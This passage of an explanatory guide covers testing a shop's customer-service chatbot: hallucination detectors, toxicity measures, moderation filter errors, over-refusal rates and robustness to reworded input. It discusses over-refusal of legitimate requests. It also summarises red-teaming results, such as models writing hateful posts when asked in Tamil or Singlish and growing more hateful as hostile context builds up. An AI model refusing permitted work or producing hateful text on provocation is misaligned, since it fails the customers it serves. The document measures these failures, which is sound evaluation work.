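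A low probability may reflect a choice of words rather than a doubtful fact. The model might split its probability between "14 days" and "a fortnight", which are the same return period. Averaging also hides which part of the answer was uncertain.

*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) describes a detector that tracks how the probabilities of the 20 leading candidates at each position change through an answer. The detector is a small neural network with about five million parameters, trained on roughly 60,000 labelled answers. On a collection of existing test sets, it reached an F1 score of 0.67, compared with 0.43 for the best model that used only averages over the whole answer. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. Here it is averaged over hallucinated and sound answers. The order of the probabilities therefore seems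 to carry useful information.

HALT needs a separately trained detector for each language model, so a shop would need many labelled answers from the model it uses. Shapiro and colleagues write that most modern developer interfaces return the top 20 probabilities, but the shop should check that its provider does so for its chosen model.

A tester can also ask the chatbot whether its answer is true and read the probability it assigns to "true" or "false". A tester without access to these probabilities can only ask the chatbot to state its confidence in words.

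### Probes on internal states

To produce each word of an answer, a model passes long lists of numbers, called internal states, through dozens of layers of calculation. A probe is a small classifier that learns to use these numbers to separate true answers from false ones. To build one, researchers collect answers labelled true or false, run them through the model and train the classifier on the saved internal states.

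SAPLMA, a 2023 probe, uses the internal state at a single layer. A newer method, DRIFT, uses the differences between four of the upper layers. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) first breaks the internal states of Google's Gemma-2-9B into 131,072 features, most of which are zero for any given text. It then trains a probe on the 100 features that contribute most to choosing a wrong word over the right one.

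Probes don't need repeated answers, and they may detect a confident error from the model's internal states even when the text shows no doubt. In the study by Kim and colleagues, detectors that used internal states were the only uncertainty-based group that caught persistent errors more often than correctable ones. But a probe requires access to those internal states, so a company that uses a closed model through an API can't use one.

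| Method | What it needs | Usable through a developer interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The text of one answer | Yes |
| SelfCheckGPT | The text of several answers | Yes |
| Semantic entropy from counts, as above | The text of several answers | Yes |
| Semantic entropy weighted by probability | Several answers and their token probabilities | Only if the provider returns them |
| Perplexity, HALT | Token probabilities | Only if the provider returns them |
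| SAPLMA, DRIFT, HalluSAE | Internal states | No |

### PARALLAX and the flaw in the benchmarks

Many papers report that such detectors work very well. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested 22 methods on six corpora to check these results. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

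Four of the corpora, HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions, put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. A detector may then respond to differences in wording that are unrelated to whether the model would have made the mistake. To show this, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that only compares the words of the hallucinated and reference answers, using no information from the model. It scored 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

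DRIFT, which the researchers designed themselves, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same questions. HalluSAE also relies on HaluEval, so its good results there would need a similar check.

The prompts in the other two corpora, HaluBench and RAGTruth, contain no ready-made answers. On HaluBench, most established methods scored between 0.50 and 0.67, but SAPLMA and DRIFT both reached 0.91. On RAGTruth, which contains answers based on retrieved passages, Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, close to guessing. But their results table has two exceptions. A method that measures how much internal states vary between repeated answers scored 0.78, and a probe called PRISM scored 0.39.

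The 0.91 on HaluBench is less reliable than it looks, because the word-comparison baseline scored 0.77 there. Wording therefore reveals a good deal about which answers are hallucinated in this corpus too. Probes also transferred poorly between corpora. DRIFT scored 0.52 when trained on HaluBench and tested on RAGTruth. The study covers 12 models, but it tested all 22 methods on only one of them, Llama-3.3-70B. It tested only a handful of methods on the others, using two of the corpora.

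### OpenHalDet and the disagreement over RAGTruth

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), published a month later, reports a more favourable comparison. It covers 16 detectors and 17 datasets, which include summaries, mathematics, code, tool use and ordinary questions. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters wrote all the answers. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then labelled each answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the researchers excluded the abstentions.

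Both studies used RAGTruth, and their results for the same methods differ considerably:

| Method | AUROC in PARALLAX | AUROC in OpenHalDet, lowest to highest of four models |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 0.54 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Average token probability or perplexity | 0.52 | 0.62–0.74 |
| SAPLMA | 0.46 | 0.70–0.78 |
| MIND, a probe that needs no human labels | 0.51 | 0.63–0.84 |
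| PRISM | 0.39 | 0.60–0.80 |

Part of the gap may come from which models wrote the answers. Human experts labelled RAGTruth's original answers before Llama-3.3-70B existed, so PARALLAX was probably examining that model's internal states as it processed answers that other models had written. Those states might reveal little about why another model went wrong. In OpenHalDet, each detector examined the model that had produced the answer, which is closer to what a validator would do.

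The labels differ too. GPT-4o-mini makes mistakes, and some detectors may have learned to predict its labels rather than the truth. An automatic judge also labelled HaluBench, where PARALLAX found its best results. PARALLAX used its own reimplementation of MIND, which could account for some of MIND's gap. Settling the question would require human labels on the tested model's own answers.

SAPLMA is among the stronger methods in both OpenHalDet and PARALLAX, and it scored 0.74 to 0.81 on question answering in OpenHalDet. In OpenHalDet, semantic entropy scored only 0.59 to 0.66 on question answering and 0.51 to 0.61 on RAGTruth. PARALLAX tested probes that predict semantic entropy rather than semantic entropy itself, and most of their scores were also close to chance. In both studies, a method's score could change greatly with the corpus and the model.

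Methods with more access to the model weren't reliably better. On Llama-3.2-3B in OpenHalDet, methods that used only text averaged 0.661, those that used probabilities 0.665, and those that used internal states 0.659. The best individual methods used internal states, but several other internal-state methods were among the worst. With only text available, comparing repeated answers generally worked better than asking the model how confident it was. On the same model, the text-only methods that compared answers averaged between 0.68 and 0.69, while stated confidence averaged 0.58.

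Methods also differ in how much computing they need. Hussain and Kantarcioglu estimate that SelfCheckGPT takes about ten minutes of GPU time per question with a 70-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues found repeated sampling more worthwhile for reasoning and code than for ordinary questions, where methods that need less computing often did about as well.

### What the shop can use a detector for

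None of these detectors is accurate enough to measure the shop's failure rate directly. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chatbot gives 2,000 answers about products and 60 of them (3%) are false. A detector with a sensitivity and a specificity of 70% would flag 42 of the false answers and 582 of the good ones. Counting every flag as a failure would give a failure rate of 31%.

The detector can still help decide which answers a person checks first. Of the 624 flagged answers, 6.7% are false, more than twice the share in the whole set, so a reviewer who started with them would find mistakes faster. The other 18 false answers would be among the 1,376 that the detector did not flag, and some of them may be the confident errors that the chatbot repeats every time.

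To estimate the failure rate, the shop's validator should check a random sample of answers against manufacturers' specifications. The validator can then use any remaining time to check answers outside that sample that the detector flagged. If these checks show that the chatbot often gets the chargers for discontinued laptops wrong, the builders could add a specification page for those laptops or instruct the chatbot to refer such questions to staff.

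## Measuring toxic and offensive answers

A validator can check which charger fits a laptop against the manufacturer's specification, but has no such reference for whether a reply is insulting, and so needs a written rule before counting offensive replies. The evidence that toxicity makes people leave is too weak to base that rule on, so the company has to decide for itself what its chatbot must not say.

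### Writing the rule

IMDA advises having people who can represent the chatbot's users write or review the test cases, because an outsider may miss local euphemisms.

The invented shop's rule has five categories, each with an open and an implied example:

| Category | Open form | Implied form |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | A slur against a nationality | "People from there never read instructions" |
| Insult | "You're an idiot" | "Most customers manage this without help" |
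| Threat | "We'll make you regret that review" | "Remember that we have your address" |
| Sexual content | An explicit remark | A suggestive comment on a customer's photo |
| Company policy | Swearing | "You get what you pay for with that brand" |

The implied examples matter most, because they contain no word a blocklist could catch. The rule also needs examples of what is allowed. "That was a stupid question" insults the customer, but "That was a stupid mistake on our part" doesn't, even though both use the word "stupid".

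Researchers build test sets from pairs like these. HateCheck, a public set for testing hate-speech detectors, contains hateful and harmless sentences that share a slur or a swear word. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that four detectors tested on it in 2021 handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, but correctly passed only about 18% to 40% of the sentences in which people used a slur about their own group in a friendly or proud way. A validator who writes a few pairs for each category can see whether a grader is reacting to a word or to how it is used.

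### Violation rate and severity

The basic measure is the violation rate:

violation rate = answers that break the rule ÷ answers tested

Counting violations treats them all alike, so validators often grade severity too. RabakBench, a set of test texts in Singapore's languages, has two severity levels for most of its categories. Under "hateful", for example, discriminatory remarks are level 1 and hate speech is level 2.

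The testing firm AIDX scored answers from a public health chatbot from Synapxe, Singapore's health technology agency, on a five-point scale. The scale ran from full refusal, the safest score, to complete compliance with an inappropriate request. IMDA reports that AIDX used about 500 benchmark cases and 700 hostile prompts, and concluded that synthetic prompts alone were not enough.

The validator should report how many answers fall at each severity level, because an average can hide the severe ones. Suppose one version of the shop's chatbot gives 12 mildly rude answers in 1,000, and another gives 6 that contain slurs. If mild answers count as 1 and slurs as 2, both versions average 0.012, but the second fails the shop's hard gate on slurs.

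### The worst answer in 25

Many published toxicity results use two measures from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). The researchers had language models continue each prompt 25 times, and an automatic grader gave every continuation a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest score for each prompt and averages these maximums over all the prompts:

expected maximum toxicity = (1/number of prompts) × Σ (highest score among the answers to each prompt)

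Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 answers scores 0.5 or more.

Suppose the shop's validator asks two questions three times each. The answers to the first score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and those to the second score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Expected maximum toxicity is (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.40, and toxicity probability is 1/2 = 50%. The average score over all six answers is 0.22, and one answer in six, or 17%, reaches 0.5. These four measures give different results for the same six answers, so a toxicity figure means little without the name of the measure.

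More attempts also make a toxic answer more likely to appear. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic answer is 22% in 25 attempts (1 − 0.99²⁵) and 10% in the ten attempts that *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) used.

All five models tested in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) had a toxicity probability near or above 50%, even for harmless prompts. If the answers to each prompt were independent, a probability of 50% means that at least 2.7% of individual answers were toxic. According to Google's *GLaM* (2021), even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for an application. At the invented shop, one in 100 would mean 200 toxic replies a month.

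Each customer normally sees one answer to a question, so the shop's pass marks should use the violation rate. Repeated attempts are more useful for the hard gates, where even one rare slur blocks the release.

### The closure of Perspective API

The scores in *RealToxicityPrompts* came from Perspective API, the standard toxicity grader for most of the past decade. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective's last day of service is 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool. IMDA's guide, published in January 2026, still lists Perspective as an example of a ready-made grader, so companies that follow it will need a substitute.

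In their review of Perspective's history, Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied the tool. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training text. They identify several weaknesses that affect a chatbot test:

- **No context.** Perspective scored a text by itself. If a customer insults a nationality and asks whether the chatbot agrees, the reply "Absolutely" is offensive, but the word alone looks harmless.
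- **A length limit.** It scored only the first 501 characters, roughly 80 to 90 words, and the published documentation did not mention this. An insult at the end of a long answer would not have affected the score.
- **Scores without a fixed meaning.** A score of 0.8 did not mean that 80% of readers would object, or that the text was twice as offensive as one scoring 0.4.
- **Silent retraining.** Jigsaw updated the model without version numbers that users could select, and announced only some of the changes.

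Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how retraining Perspective changed its scores. In February 2023 they rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* prompts, which Perspective had first scored before September 2020. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. They report a 49% net fall in the number labelled toxic, although the totals in their table (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46%.

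They also rescored stored answers from the 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for only about six months. The measured share of toxic answers changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its answers had not changed.

Old and new Perspective scores are therefore comparable only if the same version of the tool produced them. Rescoring usually lowered the numbers, so a newer chatbot could seem less toxic than its predecessor simply because Perspective had started giving the same text lower scores. A company that has kept its old chatbot's answers can still rescore them alongside the new one's until the end of December. After that, it will have to grade both sets with another tool. A company that kept only the scores can no longer make the comparison.

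Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. These scores are a fixed baseline for comparing other tools, but they don't help grade a new answer.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that the validator keep a fixed set of answers and rescore it at every test, whichever grader it uses. If these scores change, the grader has changed, and the validator has to rescore the earlier results before comparing them with new ones.

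### What can replace it

The replacements differ in what they return and in who decides what counts as toxic. The table draws on descriptions in *ExpGuard* (2026), IMDA's guide and the review by Hartmann and colleagues:

| Grader | What it returns | Who decides what counts |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, an open classifier | Probabilities for insults, threats and other types | Jigsaw, through the training data |
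| OpenAI Moderation API | Labels from a fixed list of categories | OpenAI |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Risk categories with severity levels | Microsoft |
| Llama Guard and similar open guard models | "Safe" or "unsafe", sometimes with a category | Whoever writes the policy in the prompt |
| A general judge model | Whatever the validator asks for | The validator |

Detoxify runs on a company's own computers, so nobody can change it without the company knowing. But it was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, so it applies the same definition of toxicity as Perspective. According to its documentation, it also scores swearing as toxic regardless of the speaker's intent. OpenAI's service is free and easy to connect, but OpenAI can change the model behind the "latest" name, and this kind of change made old Perspective scores unreliable.

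Guard models and judge models can apply the shop's own policy, including its ban on sneering at competitors' brands. The policy then becomes part of the grader, so the validator has to record its exact wording and the model version with every result.

In *TriEval*, Srikantha, Singh and colleagues (2026) rejected Perspective partly because an outside service can change or close. Instead, they had Anthropic's Claude Haiku grade answers against a written rubric. The whole evaluation, which also covered bias and truthfulness, cost less than $2. But Claude Haiku is also an outside service, and it was one of the four models under test, so its own answers were among those it graded. A shop should use a judge that isn't one of the models it is testing.

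The test grader should also be independent of the chatbot's output filter. If the same classifier does both jobs at the same threshold, the filter removes every answer the grader would flag, so the measured violation rate will be close to zero no matter how many insults the classifier misses.

### How often these graders are wrong

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services. Error rates depended on the kind of text. On ToxiGen, a largely synthetic set with many implied insults, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts but flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. On HateXplain, a set of short, openly worded posts, Perspective missed 21% of the hateful posts but flagged 42% of the harmless ones. Amazon's service showed the same pattern. It missed 52% and wrongly flagged 7% on ToxiGen, and missed 20%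 and wrongly flagged 44% on HateXplain.

A support chatbot is more likely to belittle a customer politely than to use a slur, so the ToxiGen results are probably the better warning for the shop. But the services have changed since the audit, and a validator can find the current error rates only by testing a grader on examples like the shop's own.

Newer guard models can still raise many false alarms. *Exstill* (2026) compares two Polyglot-DC guards with four public ones on 72,229 items in six languages. The larger Polyglot guard flagged 9.8% of harmless content, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. The comparison comes from the makers of the Polyglot guards. The harmless texts come from benchmarks, which tend to include difficult cases, so the rates could be much lower on ordinary shop replies.

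As with hallucination detectors, most flags can be false when violations are rare. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. On English texts about bullying, it caught 89.1% of the harmful cases and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. Half of the test set was harmful, and 98% of the service's flags were right. If only 100 of 10,000 messages were bullying, it would flag about 89 of them and 168 harmless messages, so about a third of its flags would be right.

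Tuzhykov also ran all 2,332 cases three times and found that 3.2% received a different decision in at least one run. The validator should therefore grade some answers more than once and, as with any automatic grader, correct the final rate for the grader's known errors.

### Dialect and language

Graders also make different errors for different groups of customers. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which hate-speech models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. This matters most for the shop's input filter, which could block a polite question because of the customer's dialect.

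Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in 11 languages, using pairs of harmful and harmless texts that looked alike. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling the harmful text from the harmless one. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but still performed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. Two of the three researchers work at Tuteliq, which sells the service that Tuzhykov tested, but they left commercial products out of the comparison.

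They also warn against reporting only false alarms. A filter that never flags Tamil text has no false alarms in Tamil, but it also misses every toxic answer in that language.

RabakBench contains the same 1,341 texts in Singlish (Singapore's English-based creole), Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, ran 13 safety filters on it and reported their F1 scores, given here as percentages:

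| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 | 47.3 |
| Perspective API | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 | 28.4 |

WildGuard is nearly as good as the best filters in Singlish but almost useless in Tamil, so an English result doesn't show how well a filter works in other languages. The high scores are also less impressive than they seem, because 76.6% of the texts are unsafe. A filter that flagged every text would have an F1 of about 87, higher than any real filter's average. The set is therefore good for finding filters that miss harm, but weak for finding those that flag too much. Chua and colleagues did find false alarms when they read individual cases.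 For example, most filters treated a common Singlish expression of frustration about jumping onto the train tracks as a serious sign of self-harm.

### Toxic replies in Singapore's languages

Chatbots can also write more offensive text in some languages than in others. In September 2025, Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, published tests of six language models in English and Singapore's other common languages. In one task the model replied to a hateful remark. In another it had to rewrite a hateful statement as a social media post. The table gives the percentage of hateful responses for two of the models, GPT-4o mini and SeaLLM, which its developers tuned for Southeast Asian languages:

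| Task and model | English | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply, GPT-4o mini | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Reply, SeaLLM | 2.9 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 1.2 | 14.6 |
| Post, GPT-4o mini | 1.5 | 32.2 | 15.0 | 15.6 | 45.0 |
| Post, SeaLLM | 9.4 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 39.0 | 36.5 |

GPT-4o mini almost never replied hatefully in any language, but when asked to write a hateful post in Tamil, it did so in 45% of attempts. Its answers differed between languages mainly when it was asked to do something harmful. SeaLLM's regional tuning didn't make it safer overall.

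The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. GPT-4o mini also labelled all the responses, including its own, and may recognise hate less well in Tamil than in English, though Hu and colleagues found that its labels agreed well with people's on a sample. The shop should therefore run the provocations in every language its customers use and report each language separately.

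### Harmless prompts and long conversations

Most of the shop's customers are polite, so the validator also needs to know how often the chatbot is rude to them. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared basic language models with versions trained to follow instructions. After harmless prompts, the toxicity probability was 20.3% for the basic Llama 3.1 8B and 2.6% for its instruction-trained version, compared with 21.7% and 4.7% for Mistral 7B. After toxic prompts, even the instruction-trained versions had toxicity probabilities of 63% and 79%.

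Zhang and colleagues describe toxicity probability as an average score, but several of their values are higher than the corresponding maximum. It is probably the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic answer, as in *RealToxicityPrompts*. The scores come from Perspective, and a later version of it might have scored the same answers differently. Still, the difference between basic and instruction-trained models is large.

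In the same study, models also tended to repeat the kind of language in the prompt. A customer who swears about a lost parcel may therefore get a ruder reply than one who asks politely. The shop should test angry but legitimate complaints as a separate group, because these customers aren't trying to provoke the chatbot.

Rudeness can also build up over a conversation. Hu and colleagues found that SEA-LION, another regional model, gave hateful replies in 0.9% of the Chinese cases when it was prompted with only the remark, but in 61.5% when its context already contained two hateful exchanges. Those exchanges were artificial, but a chatbot's context also includes its own earlier replies, so one rude reply may make the next more likely.

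For long conversations, IMDA suggests counting the turns before harmful content appears, and recommends red teaming. The validator can also report the share of conversations with at least one violation. If each reply had an independent 0.5% chance of being belittling, 4.9% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one. But a chatbot may imitate the tone of its earlier replies, so the replies are unlikely to be independent, and the validator has to test whole conversations to measure the real share.

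An offensive reply sometimes comes from the shop's own documents. If retrieval covers customer reviews, the chatbot may repeat an insult from one of them. IMDA suggests searching such collections for offensive material, then removing it, redacting it or instructing the model not to repeat it.

### AILuminate

For general harms, a company can start with AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. According to IMDA, the public set has 100 prompts in each of 12 categories, including hate, sexual content, violent crimes, self-harm and specialised advice. Testers can request the full set of 24,000 prompts from MLCommons. Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's free testing tool, includes nine of the categories.

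MLCommons gives each system one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. To earn Excellent, a system must break the rules in fewer than 0.1% of its answers. The other grades compare the system's violation rate with that of a reference based on open models. A system graded Good has roughly the same rate as the reference, and one graded Poor has a rate more than three times as high.

A relative grade can help the shop choose a model, but it doesn't show whether the finished chatbot meets the shop's limits. The 1,200 public prompts are also too few to show that the chatbot meets the 0.1% standard. Even if none of them produced a violation, the true rate on similar prompts could be as high as 0.25%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without a violation.

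The benchmark also covers much more than toxicity. A chatbot that never insults anyone could still lose marks for its answers about weapons, so the shop should look at the results for each category. IMDA recommends AILuminate for Western settings and notes that it is not adapted to Singapore or Southeast Asia.

### Over-refusal tests

The measure for the opposite failure is the over-refusal rate:

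over-refusal rate = legitimate requests refused ÷ legitimate requests asked

XSTest is a public test set that contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts. One of the safe prompts is a question about how to make one's wife "explode with laughter". If a chatbot refuses ten of the 250 safe prompts, its over-refusal rate is 4%. A chatbot that answered every prompt would have an over-refusal rate of zero, so testers should also check that their chatbot refuses the unsafe ones.

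An electronics shop's chatbot may rightly decline many of the safe prompts because they are unrelated to electronics. IMDA therefore suggests a custom set of prompts for specialised applications. The fictional shop could use questions such as "How do I strip a speaker cable?" and "Will this surge protector stop my laptop getting fried?" The validator can pair each question with a similar one that the chatbot should refuse.

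The validator should also record whether each refusal gives a reason and offers a member of staff.

### Choosing a filter threshold

If the chatbot gives too many offensive answers or refuses too many harmless questions, the filters are the first thing to check. The simplest filters block messages that contain a word on a list. Some also catch disguised spellings by counting the single-character changes between a word in the message and a word on the list. "H8te" is one change from "hate", but so is "hat", so a filter that blocks every word one change away will also block innocent messages.

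A classifier filter scores each answer, and the builders choose the threshold at which it blocks. A lower threshold catches more offensive answers but also blocks more good ones. To choose a threshold, the validator needs answers that people have marked as offensive or not.

Suppose the shop's validator has 200 unacceptable answers and 1,000 good ones, and runs them all through the output filter. The shop sends 20,000 answers a month, and people's marks on a random sample suggest that 100 of these would be unacceptable without a filter. All the figures are invented:

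| Threshold | Unacceptable answers missed, of 200 | Good answers blocked, of 1,000 | Missed per month | Good answers blocked per month | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 80 | 5 | 1,592 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 24 | 30 | 12 | 597 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 50 | 10 | 25 | 199 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 110 | 2 | 55 | 40 | 53% |

The shop's staff can take 900 extra conversations a month. If the chatbot already sends them 540 customers by refusing legitimate requests, and every good answer that the filter blocks sends them another, the filter can block at most 360 good answers a month. Chua and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 as the standard setting in a test because most practitioners would choose it intuitively. Here, 0.5 would block too many good answers, while 0.7 would stay within the limit and still stop three-quarters of the unacceptable answers.

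The threshold can matter as much as the classifier. In the 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective gave a random hateful ToxiGen text a higher score than a random harmless one 83% of the time. But it classified only 62% of the texts correctly, which suggests that the threshold was too high for implied hate.

A single threshold of 0.7 would be too high for slurs, threats and sexual remarks, where the shop accepts no failures. If the classifier scores each category separately, the builders can set a lower threshold for these and add a word list for slurs. IMDA suggests looking up the score of every answer the classifier missed. A slightly lower threshold would catch a belittling reply that scored 0.65. A reply that scored 0.05 needs a different classifier, because a threshold low enough to catch it would also block a large share of the good answers.

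The validator should check the chosen threshold on marked answers that weren't used to choose it, since a threshold usually looks better on the examples used to select it than on new ones. The 40 blocked good answers a month in the last row is a rough estimate, because two false alarms in 1,000 are consistent with anything from about 11 to 145 a month.

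## Measuring robustness to reworded and noisy input

The invented shop's test set contains each refund question in one wording, or at most a few. Customers will ask the same question in hundreds of ways, with misspellings and slang, and sometimes in another language. A robustness test estimates how much worse the chatbot does on those versions.

### Changes that should and shouldn't alter the answer

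Someone who types "hedphones" has the same right to a refund as someone who spells the word correctly, so the chatbot should give both the same answer. But its answer should change if the headphones arrived six weeks ago instead of three, because the limit for refunds is 30 days. The validator needs to test both kinds of change, because a chatbot that gave everyone the same answer would always pass a test made only of typos and rewordings.

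Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted both tests from software engineering for programs that process language. Their method, CheckList, includes invariance tests, in which a change to the input should leave the output the same, and directional expectation tests, in which the output should change in a way the tester states beforehand. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline shouldn't make a program rate the tweet as more positive. Google's commercial service failed tests of this sort on 35% of tweets. Swapping two neighbouring letters changed the verdicts of three commercial services on 6% to 10% of tweets. Those services are long out of date, but validators can use the same tests on a chatbot:

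| Change | Example for the invented shop | Expected effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | "can i retrun my hedphones" | Same refund period and conditions |
| Slang | "any chance i can send these cans back" | Same refund period and conditions |
| Rewording | "What if I change my mind about my headphones?" | Same refund period and conditions |
| Language | "¿Puedo devolver mis auriculares?" | Same facts, in Spanish |
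| Date | Delivery six weeks ago instead of three | "Yes" becomes "no" |
| Product | A different laptop | The charger for that laptop |
| Place | Delivery abroad | The overseas delivery charge |

Neither test needs a full answer key, so the validator can run them on thousands of old customer emails. But a chatbot that promises 60 days however the question is worded passes the invariance test, even if 60 days is wrong.

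In *SCORE*, Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,412 questions about how natural hazards affect infrastructure in particular places, and had two models answer them using retrieved research abstracts. They then asked each question again in different words, and again with a different hazard or place. Answers to the reworded questions agreed closely with the original answers, with average scores of 0.86 to 0.89. Agreement fell when the hazard or place changed, as it should, but it fell less for Gemini 2.5 than for GPT-4o. Shomee and colleagues suspect that Gemini gave more generic answers, which fit many situations. Testing with paraphrases alone wouldn't reveal this fault in a shop chatbot that always replied "It depends on the item, please see our refund page."

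Li, Wang and colleagues point out in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) that similarity scores can also miss a changed number or conclusion. The validator should therefore compare the claims that matter, such as the refund period and who pays the postage. In an expected-change test, the new answer must be correct as well as different. The hardest cases fall just inside or just outside the limit, such as 29 and 31 days.

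### Four measures

The simplest measure compares the score on the changed questions with the score on the originals:

performance drop = 1 − (score on changed questions ÷ score on original questions)

If accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, the relative drop is 1 − 81/90 = 10% and the absolute drop is nine percentage points. Published results don't always make clear which of the two they report.

With several wordings, the validator can also calculate the spread:

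spread = score on the best wording − score on the worst wording

If the shop's chatbot scores between 83% and 94% depending on the wording, the spread is 11 points. Some spread appears by chance, and it tends to grow with the number of wordings. If every answer had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, testing 100 questions in five wordings each would typically produce a spread of about seven points, even though no wording was harder than another.

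Both measures compare whole sets of answers, so they can miss questions whose results change in opposite directions. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, instead measures variation within each question. Two models paraphrased every multiple-choice question, which gave three wordings, and the model under test answered each wording with the options in eight different orders. The score, XParaCon, uses the standard deviation (SD) of the three accuracies for each question:

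XParaCon = −log₂[(1/n) × Σ SDᵢ]

Here n is the number of questions. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in all eight orders for two wordings and in four of the eight for the third. Its accuracies for the three wordings are 1, 1 and 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.24, and a set of such questions would give an XParaCon of 2.1. A higher score means more consistent answers, and each extra point halves the average standard deviation. On general-knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.19 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.43, which correspond to average standard deviations of 22 and 9 percentage points.

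These figures overstate the problem for ordinary questions, because Choi kept only questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered perfectly in some wordings but not in others, about a third of the pool. The score does not measure accuracy. On mathematics, Mistral-7B was more consistent than Llama-3.1-8B (2.73 against 1.92) but answered 34% of questions correctly, compared with Llama's 74%. When Choi trained the Llama model to be more consistent, its mathematics accuracy fell to 69%.

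The strictest measure counts only the questions that the chatbot gets right every time:

all-wordings accuracy = questions answered correctly in every wording ÷ questions asked

All-wordings accuracy, the share of questions the chatbot answers correctly in every wording, can be far below its average accuracy. Suppose the chatbot answers 100 questions in five wordings and scores 90% on each wording. If the same ten questions fail every time, all-wordings accuracy is 90%. If a different ten fail each time, it is 50%, because 50 questions fail once. If failures are independent across wordings, it is about 0.9⁵ = 59%.

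### How much noise costs current models

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied four groups of changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks:

- Word-level noise included typos, missing small words, extra spaces, and split or merged words.
- Padding put quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends of the prompt.
- Added context included a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
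- Paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, changed the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both.

They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models. The table gives the loss of accuracy from the most damaging change in each group, in percentage points, for five of the eight:

| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
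| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The largest loss came from putting quotation marks around the prompt, which cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. That is a loss of 21.6 percentage points, or a relative performance drop of about half.

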